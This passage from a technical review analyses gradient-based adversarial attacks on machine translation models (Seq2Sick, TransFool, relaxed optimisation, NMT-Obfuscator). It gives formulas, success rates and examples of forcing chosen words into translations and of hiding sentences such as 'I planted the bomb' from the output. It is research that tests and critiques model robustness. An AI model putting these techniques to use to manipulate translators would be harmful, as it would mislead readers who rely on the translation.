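As printed, the mask also blocks "Hund" itself from position 2. The loss for "Hund" would jump to 5.0, the value at position 1, and the search would try to write the word a second time. An earlier attack on image captioning by four of the same researchers, *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), avoids this by masking a position only when a different keyword holds it. Seq2Sick's explanation, that the mask sends the remaining keywords to other positions, fits the 2017 formula better than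 the one printed in Seq2Sick.

With any keyword loss, the logits at each step depend on the words the decoder has already written, and these change during the attack. Chen and colleagues dealt with this in their captioning attack by starting from the original caption and decoding again every five iterations, so that the gradient reflected the current output.

### From a gradient to real words

Write $x_1,\dots,x_N$ for the embeddings of the source words and $\delta_i$ for the shift that the attack adds to $x_i$. With $W$ as the set of embeddings of real words, the full problem is

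$$\min_{\delta}\;\Big[L(x+\delta)+\lambda_1 R(\delta)+\lambda_2 D(\delta)\Big]\quad\text{with every }x_i+\delta_i\text{ in }W$$

$$R(\delta)=\sum_{i}\|\delta_i\|_2,\qquad D(\delta)=\sum_{i}\text{dist}(x_i+\delta_i,\,W)$$

where $L$ is one of the losses above and $\text{dist}(v,W)$ is the distance from a vector $v$ to the nearest embedding in $W$. Cheng and colleagues set both weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, to 1 in the keyword experiments.

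The second term is the group lasso, which keeps most words unchanged by penalising the length of each word's shift. Attacks on images usually penalise the squared length of the change. A squared penalty pulls less as a shift gets shorter, so almost every word would keep a small shift and might end up as a different word. The group lasso pulls equally hard at any length, which brings short shifts all the way to zero. It is called "group" because it treats all the numbers in one word's shift as a group that is either zero or not.

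The third term penalises distance from the nearest real embedding, so that projection does not have to move a vector far. Its gradient is easy to compute because it depends only on the nearest word.

With a step size $\eta$, each iteration has four steps:

1. A forward and a backward pass give the gradient of the loss for every source word.
2. The group lasso step shortens each shift by $\eta\lambda_1$ and sets it to zero if it was no longer than that. With $\eta\lambda_1=0.5$, a shift of length 2 becomes 1.5 and one of length 0.4 disappears.
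3. The attack moves every shift against the gradient, $y_i=\delta_i-\eta\nabla_{\delta_i}L$.
4. Projection replaces each vector $x_i+y_i$ with the nearest real embedding, and the difference from $x_i$ becomes the new shift.

Step 3 of the algorithm printed in the paper adds the gradient. This would move the sentence away from the goal, since a lower loss means a more successful attack. Sadrizadeh and colleagues use the same combination of gradient steps and projection, but subtract the gradient. The printed algorithm also sets each shift to zero before checking whether it is long enough to shorten, so the check could never succeed. Both are probably errors in the write-up, because a search that increased the loss could hardly have reached the reported success rates.

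Projection at every iteration has the clearest evidence of any part of Seq2Sick, since all 100 summarisation attacks that projected only at the end failed. Cheng and colleagues give no comparable figures for the group lasso or the distance penalty. The penalty may do little, because it is zero whenever the vectors are real embeddings, and each projection returns them to real embeddings.

Frequent projection can leave the search stuck. If the nearest other word is at a distance of 1 and the gradient step has length 0.3, projection returns the vector to the original word, and the next gradient is the same as before. *TransFool* (2023), a later attack that aims for fluent source sentences, describes a similar problem in which the search keeps returning to earlier sentences. To avoid this, it keeps the continuous vectors and lets the steps accumulate until projection yields a new sentence.

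### Results on English–German translation

Cheng and colleagues attacked a recurrent model that reads and writes whole words, trained on 453,000 sentence pairs. The test set had 500 English sentences averaging 11.5 words. The keywords were German nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs chosen at random. The last column compares the attacked English sentence with the original on a scale from 0 to 1.

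| Goal | Success | Source words changed | Source BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different word at every position | 89.4% | 3.5 | 0.349 |
| One keyword | 100% | 1.8 | 0.705 |
| Two keywords | 91.0% | 4.0 | 0.303 |
| Three keywords | 69.6% | 5.3 | 0.205 |

The attacks change a large share of the words in these short sentences. Forcing one keyword into the translation changes about 16% of the source words, two keywords 35% and three 46%, while the non-overlapping attack changes 30%. The abstract's figure of fewer than three changed words holds for one keyword and for the non-overlapping attack on news summarisation. That attack changed between 2.2 and 2.9 words in inputs of 30 to 36 words and succeeded on 84% to 86% of them. Forcing three keywords into a summary was harder than forcing them into a translation, and succeeded on only 37% to 43% of inputs.

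On a Transformer that reads pieces of words, the one-keyword success rate was 17% lower and the source BLEU was 0.13 lower. Cheng and colleagues conclude that Transformers are more robust, but they do not name the task. *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides a better comparison, between a recurrent model and a Transformer trained on the same 31 million English–Chinese sentence pairs. Wu, Liu and colleagues reversed the Seq2Sick loss so that the attack removed the translation of a chosen source word, and they let it change only the other source words. The attack succeeded on 57.68% of examples with the recurrent model and 47.19% with the Transformer. The Transformer's translations also scored 11 BLEU points higher, so architecture may not fully explain the difference. An attack designed by Wallace and colleagues succeeded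 about equally often on both models.

Cheng and colleagues did not test random word replacement, so their results alone do not show how much the gradient contributes. Wu and colleagues made this comparison for keyword attacks on a Transformer. Seq2Sick forced a single keyword into the translation of 59.17% of sentences, whereas replacing 30% of the source tokens at random never produced the keyword. Random edits are therefore a much weaker baseline here than they were when the goal was general damage to a character-level model's output. As with the character attack, neither team compared Seq2Sick with a guided search that needs no gradients.

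### What counts as a success

The non-overlapping attack compares the original and adversarial translations position by position, so it can succeed when the words merely shift. For example, "Die Kinder spielen im Park" differs from "Kinder spielen im Park" at every position, although it only adds an article.

One of the paper's translation examples shows a similar weakness. The attack changed "A child is splashing in the water" to "A children is unionists in the water". The translation changed from "Ein Kind im Wasser" to "Kinder sind in der Wasser", followed by a hyphen and an unknown-word marker. "Wasser" appears in both outputs, first as the fourth word and then as the fifth. The new output is ungrammatical, but its meaning, "children are in the water", matches most of the new source. Cheng and colleagues do not report how much worse the translations became. When *TransFool* adapted Seq2Sick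 to damage translations in general and required the output's BLEU score to fall by at least half, the adapted attack succeeded on only 24% to 36% of sentences. Those tests used newer Transformer models, so the stricter measure alone does not explain the difference.

Keyword attacks can also succeed more directly, by putting a keyword's English translation into the source sentence. For the keywords "Hund sitzt", the paper gives a sentence about two men jumping at a beach, in which the attack replaced "swim trunks jump" with "dog Leon comes". The output begins "Zwei Männer tragen Hund, der in der Luft sitzt". "Hund" is the correct translation of "dog", so only "sitzt" is an error, since nobody sits in the attacked sentence. An attacker could have gotten "Hund" into the output by writing "dog" in the source, without using the model's weights or querying it.

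Cheng and colleagues say that the attack does not just copy the keyword into the source, and that the words it inserts tend to occur with the keyword in the training data. Their summarisation examples fit that description. To obtain "police arrest", the attack put "detectives" and "apprehended" into one news story and "cops cops" into another. However, a summary of the altered text could reasonably mention police, just as it could if the keyword had been copied in.

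To measure how common this is, Wu and colleagues used a bilingual dictionary to find successful attacks that added a translation of the keyword to a source sentence that had none. These made up 44.22% of Seq2Sick's successes, and excluding them lowers its success rate from 59.17% to about 33%. The corrected rate is approximate because a dictionary can miss related words such as "detectives" and can list senses that do not fit the sentence. Some later attacks avoid the problem by barring the keyword's translation from the source.

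Cheng and colleagues tested whether the attacked sentences kept their meaning, apart from any inserted keyword, by running an online sentiment classifier on 500 summarisation inputs. The predicted sentiment changed for only 2.2% of them, which they took as evidence that the meaning had survived. But sentiment is a very coarse measure of meaning. In one summarisation example, the attack changed "asia 's leaders" to "lynn 's leaders", which replaces a continent with a name and need not alter the sentiment. The test also left out the translation inputs, where the attack replaced a larger share of the words.

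Cheng and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. On one summarisation dataset, it rose from 102 for the original text to 114 for the non-overlapping attack, 160 for the one-keyword attack and 352 for the two-keyword attack. They say the examples keep their syntactic structure, but perplexity more than tripled with two keywords, which suggests that those inputs were much less natural.

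Later tests on translation inputs were less favourable. *TransFool* measured how similar in meaning the original and attacked sentences were, and its version of Seq2Sick averaged between 0.67 and 0.75 on one family of Transformers, compared with 0.84 to 0.88 for its own method. In one case Seq2Sick turned a sentence about Oregon enlisting 5,000 drivers into one beginning "The most buzz is FREE, which is chooseing Games comments". The French output translates this nonsense almost word for word. When people rated 100 attacked sentences for Wu and colleagues, they judged 21% of the Seq2Sick sentences meaningful, 63% mediocre and 16% meaningless. Kalikman and colleagues found the same tendency in a search that swaps tokens without projection. Unless a constraint prevents it, that search finds text that is hard to translate only because it is nonsense.

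Loss of meaning can also make an attack appear to work without access to the target's weights. *TransFool* tested Seq2Sick inputs built on one model against another, mBART50. For English–French, 25.97% succeeded, compared with 25.53% for inputs built with mBART50's own gradients. These similar rates are weak evidence that the attack transfers, because the test compares each output with a reference translation of the original sentence, and a faithful translation of the altered sentence will also get a low score.

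### Are translation models intrinsically more robust?

Although their attacks had high success rates, Cheng and colleagues conclude that sequence-to-sequence models are intrinsically more robust than image classifiers. They argue that people notice changes to text more easily than changes to an image. They also note that a classifier chooses among perhaps 10 or 1,000 labels, while a translation model has an almost unlimited number of possible outputs. To force one particular sentence, the attacker must find an input in a tiny part of the search space, and the model may be unable to produce some sentences at all.

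However, a visible change protects only people who can read the source text, and many people use machine translation because they can't, as in the 2017 arrest.

The argument based on the size of the output space is weaker, and the captioning experiments of Chen and colleagues are good evidence against it. A captioning model also has an almost unlimited number of possible outputs, but its input is an image. Their attack made the model produce an exact chosen caption for 95.8% of 1,000 images, and three chosen keywords for 96.0%. The model had written the chosen captions for other images, so the result applies only to the kinds of sentences it normally produces. For those sentences, the number of possible outputs gave little protection. The keyword loss was nearly the same as in Seq2Sick, so the lower success rate with three keywords in translation is probably due more to the difficulty of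 searching over words, although the models and tasks also differ.

Some text models can produce harmful sentences when an attacker finds the right input, even though text models may not be able to produce every sentence. In *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, He and Glass (2019) searched for inputs that would make dialogue models produce malicious responses chosen in advance. They found inputs that gave a significant number of these responses a large probability.

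How hard it is to force keywords into a translation depends on the attack as well as the model. If Seq2Sick inserts three keywords by changing five words of the source sentence, five changes are enough for that sentence. If it fails, a successful set of changes may still exist. In a sentence of twelve words with a vocabulary of 40,000, there are about 100 billion ways to replace two words, and Seq2Sick examines one sentence per iteration. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) makes the same point about attacks in general and proposes testing the attack on a version of the model built to be vulnerable. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the original model is not good evidence of robustness. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) applied a similar check to language models and found that text attacks missed most of the solutions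 known to exist, while attacks through images succeeded every time.

Seq2Sick has missed many solutions on translation models as well. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues tried to put "krieg" (war) into German translations, Seq2Sick succeeded on 27.41% of sentences and their own search on 83.84%, with the same Transformer. The first figure alone could have made the model look fairly robust. They did not exclude cases where a word for war was added to the source, so the second figure may overstate the number of real errors, but it shows that the keyword could be forced into the translation far more often than Seq2Sick managed.

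An average success rate also leaves out the cases that matter most for security. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) observes that standard evaluations measure average robustness and give no information about the samples that are easiest to attack. In machine translation, the serious cases are sentences where one plausible replacement produces a harmful word. A model could have many such sentences even if most randomly chosen keywords were hard to insert.

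To show that translation models are more robust than image classifiers, researchers would also need a common scale for the two kinds of attack. Cheng and colleagues did not attack an image classifier in their experiments, and there is no obvious way to compare replacing two words with slightly changing every pixel.

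## Attacks that keep the source sentence fluent

Seq2Sick often turned source sentences into nonsense, and a bad translation of nonsense is weak evidence that the translation model is flawed. Later attacks add constraints that keep the source readable and close to its original meaning. Most adopt the standard Michel and colleagues proposed in 2019, that an edit must preserve the meaning of the source while destroying the meaning of the translation.

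### Measuring both sides

To apply the standard, Michel and colleagues compute one number for the source and one for the translation. The source similarity, $s_{src}$, compares the original sentence $x$ with the edited sentence $\hat{x}$ on a scale from 0 to 1. For the translation, let $y$ be the reference, $y_M$ the model's translation of the original and $\hat{y}_M$ its translation of the edited sentence. With $s$ as a score such as BLEU or chrF, the relative fall is

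$$d_{tgt}=\frac{s(y,y_M)-s(y,\hat{y}_M)}{s(y,y_M)}$$

or zero if the score rises. A fall from 60 to 45 and a fall from 40 to 30 both give 0.25, which makes easy and difficult language pairs comparable. The attack succeeds if $s_{src}+d_{tgt}>1$, meaning that the translation lost more than the source did. With a source similarity of 0.85, the translation must lose more than 15% of its score.

A fall in BLEU alone is weak evidence of a translation error, because a correct translation of a changed sentence also gets a lower score. Suppose a translation has 27 words, about the average length in the test set for several attacks below. The attacker changes four well-separated words in the source, and the model translates all four changes correctly. The new translation still matches the old one in 23 of 27 words, 18 of 26 pairs, 13 of 25 triples and 8 of 24 sequences of four, so BLEU is 0.57. With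 five changes it is 0.43. Many papers count an attack as successful if BLEU falls by more than half, so five edits could meet that criterion even if the model translated them all correctly.

The choice of score also matters, because chrF matches human judgment better than BLEU does, though still only roughly. Annotators rated how similar in meaning the original and attacked sentences were, from 0 (completely different, or one is meaningless) to 5 (equal in meaning and well formed). On the French sources, the correlation with these ratings was 0.59 for chrF and 0.42 for BLEU. On the English translations, it was 0.50 for chrF and 0.36 for BLEU.

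Michel and colleagues then compared three gradient attacks that replace up to three words. The first allows any replacement, the second allows only the ten nearest neighbours in embedding space, and the third swaps letters within a word to make it out-of-vocabulary. The table shows chrF results for a French–English subword Transformer. On this scale, the sum must exceed 100.

| Allowed replacement | Source similarity | Fall in translation score | Sum |
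|---|---|---|---|
| Any token | 72.7 | 25.3 | 97.9 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 76.5 | 18.6 | 95.2 |
| Swapped letters | 88.0 | 17.9 | 105.8 |

Only the letter swaps passed consistently across three languages and four models. The nearest-neighbour attack failed every time, damaging the source more than the translation on average. One of its edits changed "Pourquoi faire cela ?" (why do this?) to "interrogez faire cela ?", which is not valid French. The comparison may favour letter swaps, since chrF counts matching characters and a swap leaves most of them in place. But letter swaps produce visible typing errors, so none of the three attacks both kept the text fluent and passed consistently.

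Preserving meaning also matters for defence, because adversarial training pairs the edited source with the original translation. If the edit changed the meaning, the model learns a mistranslation. When Michel and colleagues trained a model only on unconstrained edits, its chrF on clean French–English text fell from 55.67 to 53.39. Training only on letter swaps kept chrF at 55.60 and reduced the damage from letter-swap attacks from 23.6% to 15.7%.

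### Choosing among words that fit the context

A language model can supply replacements that fit the sentence. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, use one to propose candidates and the gradient to choose among them. Their method typically picks a quarter of the source positions at random. At each position, a language model that reads the context on both sides lists its ten most probable words, and the method selects

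$$x_i'=\arg\max_{x\in V_i}\cos\big(e(x)-e(x_i),\,g_i\big)$$

where $V_i$ is the list without the original word, $e$ gives a word's embedding and $g_i$ is the gradient of the translation loss at that position.

The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so it measures only direction, not distance. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) and two candidates would move the embedding by (3, 4) and (1, 0). Their first-order estimates are 3 and 1, but their cosines are 0.6 and 1, so the second candidate ranks higher by cosine. Using the cosine removes the preference for long steps, where the linear estimate is least reliable, but it can also mean choosing a less damaging word.

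The method is "doubly" adversarial because it also alters the decoder's input. During training, a decoder normally receives the correct earlier words of the translation. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey replace some of these words, mainly at positions that the attention layers link to changed source words, and still train the model to produce the original translation. This prepares the decoder for its own errors, which would otherwise affect every later word.

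Training on these inputs improved Chinese–English translation of clean text by an average of 2.25 BLEU points and raised a large English–German model's score from 28.40 to 30.01. It helped more on noisy text. When the researchers replaced 15% of the Chinese words with similar ones, the ordinary model fell from 44.59 to 35.71 and the model trained on these inputs fell from 46.95 to 39.89, which widened the gap between them from 2.4 points to 4.2.

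The gradient's share of this gain is unclear. Training the translator together with the language models gave 45.08 on the clean Chinese–English validation set, and adding the altered source sentences raised this only to 45.23. Altering the decoder's input instead gave 46.26, and altering both gave 46.95. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey did not test a random choice among the ten candidates, and their noisy test sentences did not come from a gradient attack. A word that fits the context may also change the meaning. In their opening example, changing "he" to "she" in a Chinese sentence about a disabled man turned "he is a handicapped person" into "one of her handicapped people". The new translation is wrong, but training on the altered sentence with its original translation would also teach the model to translate "she" as "he".

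The gradient was also a poor guide to which positions to attack. Zeng and Xiong (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Adversarial Attack on NMT*, rebuilt the source attack for English–Chinese translation and varied only the choice of positions. Choosing positions at random did more damage than favouring those with large gradients, with the model scoring 19.2 BLEU and 22.2 BLEU respectively. Choosing the source words that received the most attention when the model produced its first output word lowered the score to 17.4, probably because an early error affects the rest of the translation.

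### TransFool

*TransFool* includes fluency and similarity in the loss, so that the gradient takes them into account at every step. The attack minimises

$$L=L_{adv}+\alpha L_{sim}+\beta L_{LM}$$

with $\alpha=20$ and $\beta=1.8$. For a source of $k$ tokens and a reference translation of $l$ tokens, the terms are

$$L_{adv}=\frac{1}{l}\sum_{t=1}^{l}\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x')$$

$$L_{sim}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(1-\cos(v_i,v_i')\big)$$

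$$L_{LM}=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log q(x_i'\mid x_1',\dots,x_{i-1}')$$

Here $x'$ is the attacked sentence, $v_i$ and $v_i'$ are a language model's embeddings of the old and new tokens, and $q$ is the probability that the language model gives each token. Lowering $L_{adv}$ makes the reference translation less probable. The similarity term is zero for unchanged tokens and favours changing only a few, as the group lasso does in Seq2Sick. The last term favours predictable text.

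The translator and the language model normally have different embeddings, so one vector cannot serve as input to both. *TransFool* trains a language model with a linear layer in front that converts the translator's embeddings into the language model's. The attacker can then move a single vector per token and compute all three gradients.

Each iteration works as follows:

1. A gradient step moves the vectors of all the tokens to lower the total loss.
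2. The linear layer converts the moved vectors, and projection picks the real token with the most similar language-model embedding for each. Most positions return to their original token.
3. If this produces a sentence that the search has not seen before, the target model translates it.
4. The search stops when the BLEU score is at most 40% of its original value, or after 500 iterations.

When the researchers measured similarity with the translator's embeddings instead of the language model's, and adjusted the settings to reach about the same success rate, source similarity fell from 0.85 to 0.78.

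Seq2Sick had turned the sentence about Oregon enlisting 5,000 drivers into nonsense. *TransFool* changed only "Oregon" to "Quebec" in the same sentence, and the French translation then left out the statement that Quebec was the most eager. This is a convincing failure because a reader would expect only the place name to change.

### Learning a distribution over tokens

Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues (2023) describe an attack that avoids projection in *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models*. They give each position in the sentence an adjustable score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the original token starts with the highest probability.

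At each step, the attack draws five samples with the Gumbel-softmax technique, which adds random noise to the scores and produces a vector close to one-hot. The model receives the corresponding mixture of token embeddings, and the attack uses the gradient to adjust the scores. After 100 steps, it draws 100 real sentences from the final probabilities and keeps the one whose translation has the lowest BLEU score.

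The loss combines a term for damage to the translation with a similarity term, but has no separate term for fluency. The similarity term uses contextual embeddings, which depend on the surrounding words, and gives more weight to rare words. A replacement therefore has to fit its context as well as resemble the word it replaces. The resulting English can still be poor. In one example, the attack changed "working group" to "working Players".

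The table compares the attacks on English–French translation. Marian is a family of Transformers that each handle one language pair, and mBART50 is a multilingual Transformer. An attack succeeds if BLEU falls by more than half. The last three columns are for Marian.

| Attack | Success, Marian | Success, mBART50 | Source similarity | BLEU loss | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TransFool* | 69.4% | 60.7% | 0.85 | 57% | 26.5 |
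| Relaxed optimisation | 71.8% | 65.2% | 0.85 | 68% | 7.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 36.5% | 30.8% | 0.82 | 36% | 1.5 |
| Seq2Sick, adapted | 27.0% | 25.5% | 0.75 | 21% | 38.9 |

Small differences between the first two rows mean little because the papers used different test sentences. The relaxed attack also has an advantage over the nearest-neighbour attack because it chooses the worst of 100 translations by the same score used to measure success.

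Averages over all sentences make Seq2Sick look better than it is, because its failed attacks often leave the sentence nearly intact. Among successful attacks on Marian, source similarity was 0.56 for Seq2Sick and 0.83 for *TransFool*. The perplexity of the source was 649 for Seq2Sick and 230 for *TransFool*.

### Were the translations wrong?

Some attacks reported as successful produced correct translations. In one *TransFool* example, the attack changed "are" to "were" in "planners are experimenting with giving drivers different choices". Before the attack, mBART50 translated "choices" as "Wahlen", which usually means elections. After it, the model used the correct past tense and the better word "Wahlmöglichkeiten". In another example, the attack altered the name of a sanctuary in a passage about a man in a wingsuit, and the model made a serious error, omitting the whole sentence about his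 flight from the French translation.

To separate translation errors from changes that faithfully reflect the altered source, the researchers translated Marian's French output back into English and compared each result with its own source sentence. BLEURT, a learned score of similarity in meaning, was 0.81 for the original sentences and 0.73 for the attacked ones. The attack therefore seems to have caused real damage, but the drop is much smaller than a 57% loss of BLEU. Part of the drop may also come from errors by the model that translated back into English. *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (2022) adds a second round trip, starting in the target language, to tell the two models' errors apart.

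Human ratings support the finding of real but limited damage. On a scale from 0 to 100, annotators gave the *TransFool* sentences 66.4 for fluency and 67.8 for similarity to the original, which means roughly equivalent meaning with some different details. They also rated Marian's output and the reference translation as French translations of each successfully attacked English sentence. The reference scored higher, even though it translates the original sentence. But the sample was small, with 90 sentences and two volunteers per survey, and the researchers discarded sentences on which the two ratings differed by 30 points or more.

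### Moving the examples to mBART50

Both attacks seem to work almost as well without the target's weights. Sadrizadeh and colleagues optimised token probabilities on Marian, drew 100 sentences from them and tested these on mBART50. The attack succeeded on 66.3% of English–French sentences, compared with 65.2% with mBART50's own gradients. For English–German the figures were 62.1% and 66.5%. WSLS, a black-box attack that replaces words without using gradients, succeeded on 55.9% of the English–French sentences. It needed 1,423 queries per sentence and about half an hour, whereas the relaxed attack needed 100 queries and 19 seconds.

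*TransFool* attacked mBART50 more successfully with Marian's gradients than with mBART50's own, succeeding on 70.2% of English–French sentences compared with 60.7%. The higher rate is suspicious because the transferred attack changed 17.1% of the source tokens, while the direct attack changed only 10.6%. Some of the additional successes may therefore be correct translations of more heavily edited sentences. The relaxed attack also changed more tokens when transferred, 14.7% compared with 8.9%.

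The tests also gave the attacker more than one attempt. *TransFool* queried mBART50 about 27 times per sentence to decide when to stop, and the relaxed attack used its 100 queries to find the most damaging sample. The results therefore show that gradients from one model can guide a short search against another, but not that a finished example works on any model.

Adversarial examples also transferred between target languages. When *TransFool* used gradients from an English–German Marian model, it succeeded on 60.5% of sentences against the English–French one. Shared weaknesses in how the models process English could explain this, but faithful translations of the edited sentences could also explain it.

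### Forcing a word while preserving similarity

The 2023 keyword attack by Sadrizadeh and colleagues, which put "krieg" into far more German translations than Seq2Sick did, uses nearly the same machinery as *TransFool*. Its loss is

$$L=-\log p(y_k=t)+\alpha L_{sim}$$

where $t$ is the keyword and $k$ the position where its logit is closest to the highest one. The attack chooses $k$ again at every iteration. It starts with $\alpha=10$ and tries 4 and then 1 if it fails, accepting a less similar source only when necessary.

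It put "guerre" (war) into 99.3% of French translations, compared with 86.7% for Seq2Sick, and took 8 seconds instead of 38. Among successful attacks, source similarity was 0.83 for "guerre" and 0.77 for "krieg", so the harder German task required larger changes to the source.

Less probable keywords were no harder to insert, unlike in the 2018 character attack. In French, the attack succeeded on 76.1% of sentences when the keyword was the model's second choice at some position, and on 85.5% when it was the 100th choice. But source similarity fell from 0.91 to 0.84.

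Inserting a second-choice word often does no harm. In the paper's example, the keyword was "programme" and the source contained the phrase "rescue package". The attack altered another word, "bureaucracy", which changed the translation of "rescue package" from "plan de sauvetage" to "programme de sauvetage". Both translations are acceptable, so the attack met its goal without making that phrase wrong. The results for "guerre" and "krieg" are more relevant to security because those words would usually be errors.

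### Hiding a sentence from the translator

An attacker can also try to make the translation leave something out. *NMT-Obfuscator Attack* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) inserts one word between an ordinary sentence and a second sentence that the attacker wants to hide. In one example, the source reports that the US National Security Agency's website was down, then continues, "Although the password is 1234, do not share it with anyone." Marian's French translation includes only the report about the website, so a French reader has no sign that the second sentence exists.

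Let $x$ be the first sentence, $t$ the sentence to hide, $\omega$ the inserted word and $y$ the model's original translation of $x$ alone. The attack looks for

$$\min_{\omega}\;L_f(x\,\|\,\omega\,\|\,t,\;y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{LM}(x\,\|\,\omega\,\|\,t)<\beta$$

where $\|$ joins pieces of text, $L_f$ is the translator's cross-entropy and $L_{LM}$ is a language model's loss. Since $y$ ends with EOS, lowering $L_f$ encourages the model to stop before it translates $t$.

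The search starts with a random word and moves its embedding down the gradient. It then finds the 20 tokens with the most similar embeddings, picks the one that makes the whole text most probable under GPT-2, an older language model, and translates the result. It repeats these steps up to 100 times, stopping once the translation is within five token edits of $y$. The table gives success rates for five hidden sentences.

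| Hidden sentence | Marian, French | Marian, German | mBART50, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| it's all fake | 92% | 70% | 78% |
| I planted the bomb | 94% | 71% | 78% |
| the secret code is HX532 | 53% | 45% | 64% |
| the revolution will begin at 6pm | 81% | 50% | 76% |
| the password is 1234, please do not share it with anyone | 58% | 14% | 58% |
| Average | 76% | 50% | 71% |

Longer sentences are generally harder to hide. The researchers confirmed this on the English–French Marian model by trying to hide longer and longer pieces of one sentence about a guarded entrance, and the attack succeeded less often as the pieces grew. But length is not the only factor. On all three models, the secret code was harder to hide than the longer sentence about the revolution.

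The success rule may exaggerate the effect of length. "It's all fake" can be three words in French, "tout est faux", so a translation that includes it could still be within five edits of the original translation and count as a success. Most successes seem to be real omissions, because the translations had an average BLEU of 0.95 or higher against the original translations. Adding three words to the end of a 27-word translation would lower BLEU to about 0.90.

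Choosing a natural word barely reduced the attack's success. The researchers compared NMT-Obfuscator with an adapted version of an earlier attack by Wallace and colleagues, which makes translation models drop text but uses conspicuous phrases. The two attacks had nearly the same average success rates, but the English–French Marian inputs had an average perplexity of 105 for NMT-Obfuscator and 194 for the earlier attack.

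Sadrizadeh and colleagues do not compare their attack with inserting no word, or with inserting a random common one such as "although" or "this". Translators sometimes omit a sentence without being attacked, and the paper does not report how often these models did so. Success rose with the number of iterations up to about 100, so repeated attempts helped, but a gradient-free search through common linking words might also work. The paper also shows one case in which DeepL, a commercial translator, omitted a sentence after the word "this".

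### Do these results conflict with "Stand Strong"?

Burnyshev and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in "Stand Strong", published the same year as *TransFool*, because the translation changed roughly in proportion to the source and no method reliably changed the translation more.

Their gradient attack uses the first-order estimate to choose token replacements. A replacement must have an embedding close to the original's, each position can change only once, and punctuation and common function words must stay. They also trained extra layers on the encoder to predict the BLEU score and used the gradient of that prediction to guide a second attack. For comparison, they tested random noise and several other methods, including WSLS. They varied the strength of each attack and plotted the similarity of the sources against the similarity of the translations.

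Unlike *TransFool*, they used the same similarity score for source sentences and translations, and compared the new translation with the old one rather than with a reference. The table shows how much more similar the old and new sources were than the old and new translations, so a positive number means the translation changed more than the source.

| Score | Gradient attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
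| chrF | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| METEOR | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase similarity | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | −0.01 | −0.01 |

chrF and METEOR count matching characters or words, whereas the other two compare learned representations of meaning. The additional damage almost disappears on the latter pair, which suggests that many of the changes were in wording.

Differences in measurement explain much of the apparent conflict. *TransFool* scores the source on similarity in meaning, which falls little when one word changes, and the translation on BLEU, which falls a lot. It changed about 14% of source tokens on the English–French Marian model, or nearly four in a sentence of 27. By the calculation above, the source would score a little under 0.6 on BLEU against the original, while the translation kept 43% of its score. The gap is roughly 0.15, close to the 0.11 that Burnyshev and colleagues found for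 their gradient attack. A similar estimate for the relaxed attack gives about 0.3, which is larger than any BLEU gap in their table of best settings, though that attack selects its examples by BLEU.

The attacks also differ. Burnyshev and colleagues did not test *TransFool* or the relaxed attack, so they cannot rule out that a better search would do more damage. *TransFool* attacked the same kind of model on the same language pair, English–Russian Marian, and reported success on 75.8% of sentences with a source similarity of 0.84. Testing both attacks with the same similarity score for source sentences and translations would show how much of that reported success is real.

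Even if a translation changes only in proportion to its source, a single wrong word can do serious harm. NMT-Obfuscator shows a larger problem with the measure. It adds a whole sentence to the source but leaves the translation almost unchanged, which would count as robustness in a test based on whether outputs change more than inputs.

### Attacks on newer translators

Large language models are now widely used for translation, but the recent literature does not appear to include a white-box attack of this kind on these models. Suitable search methods already exist, such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a 2023 method described by Kalikman and colleagues. It uses gradients to list promising replacements at every position, tests a random batch of single swaps and keeps the best. An attacker with an open model's weights could apply it to a translation prompt and add a fluency term like the one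 in *TransFool*.

Recent work on difficult translation inputs often doesn't use the translator's gradients. Some researchers prompt a language model to write hard sentences, which keeps the text fluent but, as Kalikman and colleagues point out, gives no gradient for each position. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) uses a form of reinforcement learning that needs only a score for each generated text. Michel's thesis, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), mentions earlier work of this kind, in which other researchers used his evaluation scores as rewards for a system that learns to write attacks.

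Gradient attacks have also been used on newer systems that translate speech. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adds small perturbations to audio so that Seamless, a multilingual speech translator, produces a translation the attacker chose. Audio is continuous, so the attacker can use a small change without converting it into a real word. The attack's success depended on the target language but hardly on the source language, which the researchers attribute to Seamless mapping all input languages into a shared representation of meaning. Larger perturbations worked better but were easier to hear.

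## Nonsense input that leaves the translation unchanged

Most of the attacks described so far make a small change to the source to cause a large change in the translation. An invariance attack instead replaces so many source words that the sentence loses its meaning, and it succeeds if the translation stays the same. Chaturvedi and colleagues built such an attack in 2019. Their English–German Transformer translated both "Is it something about the light?" and "Is Bald passage about the light?" as "Geht es um das Licht?" (is it about the light?).

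A translation should stay the same when the source changes only by a typing error or a synonym. But an unchanged translation is a failure if the source has become nonsense, because the reader gets a fluent sentence with no basis in the text and no sign that anything is wrong. Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that users would stop trusting a translator that gave two completely different sentences the same translation, even if one of them was meaningless.

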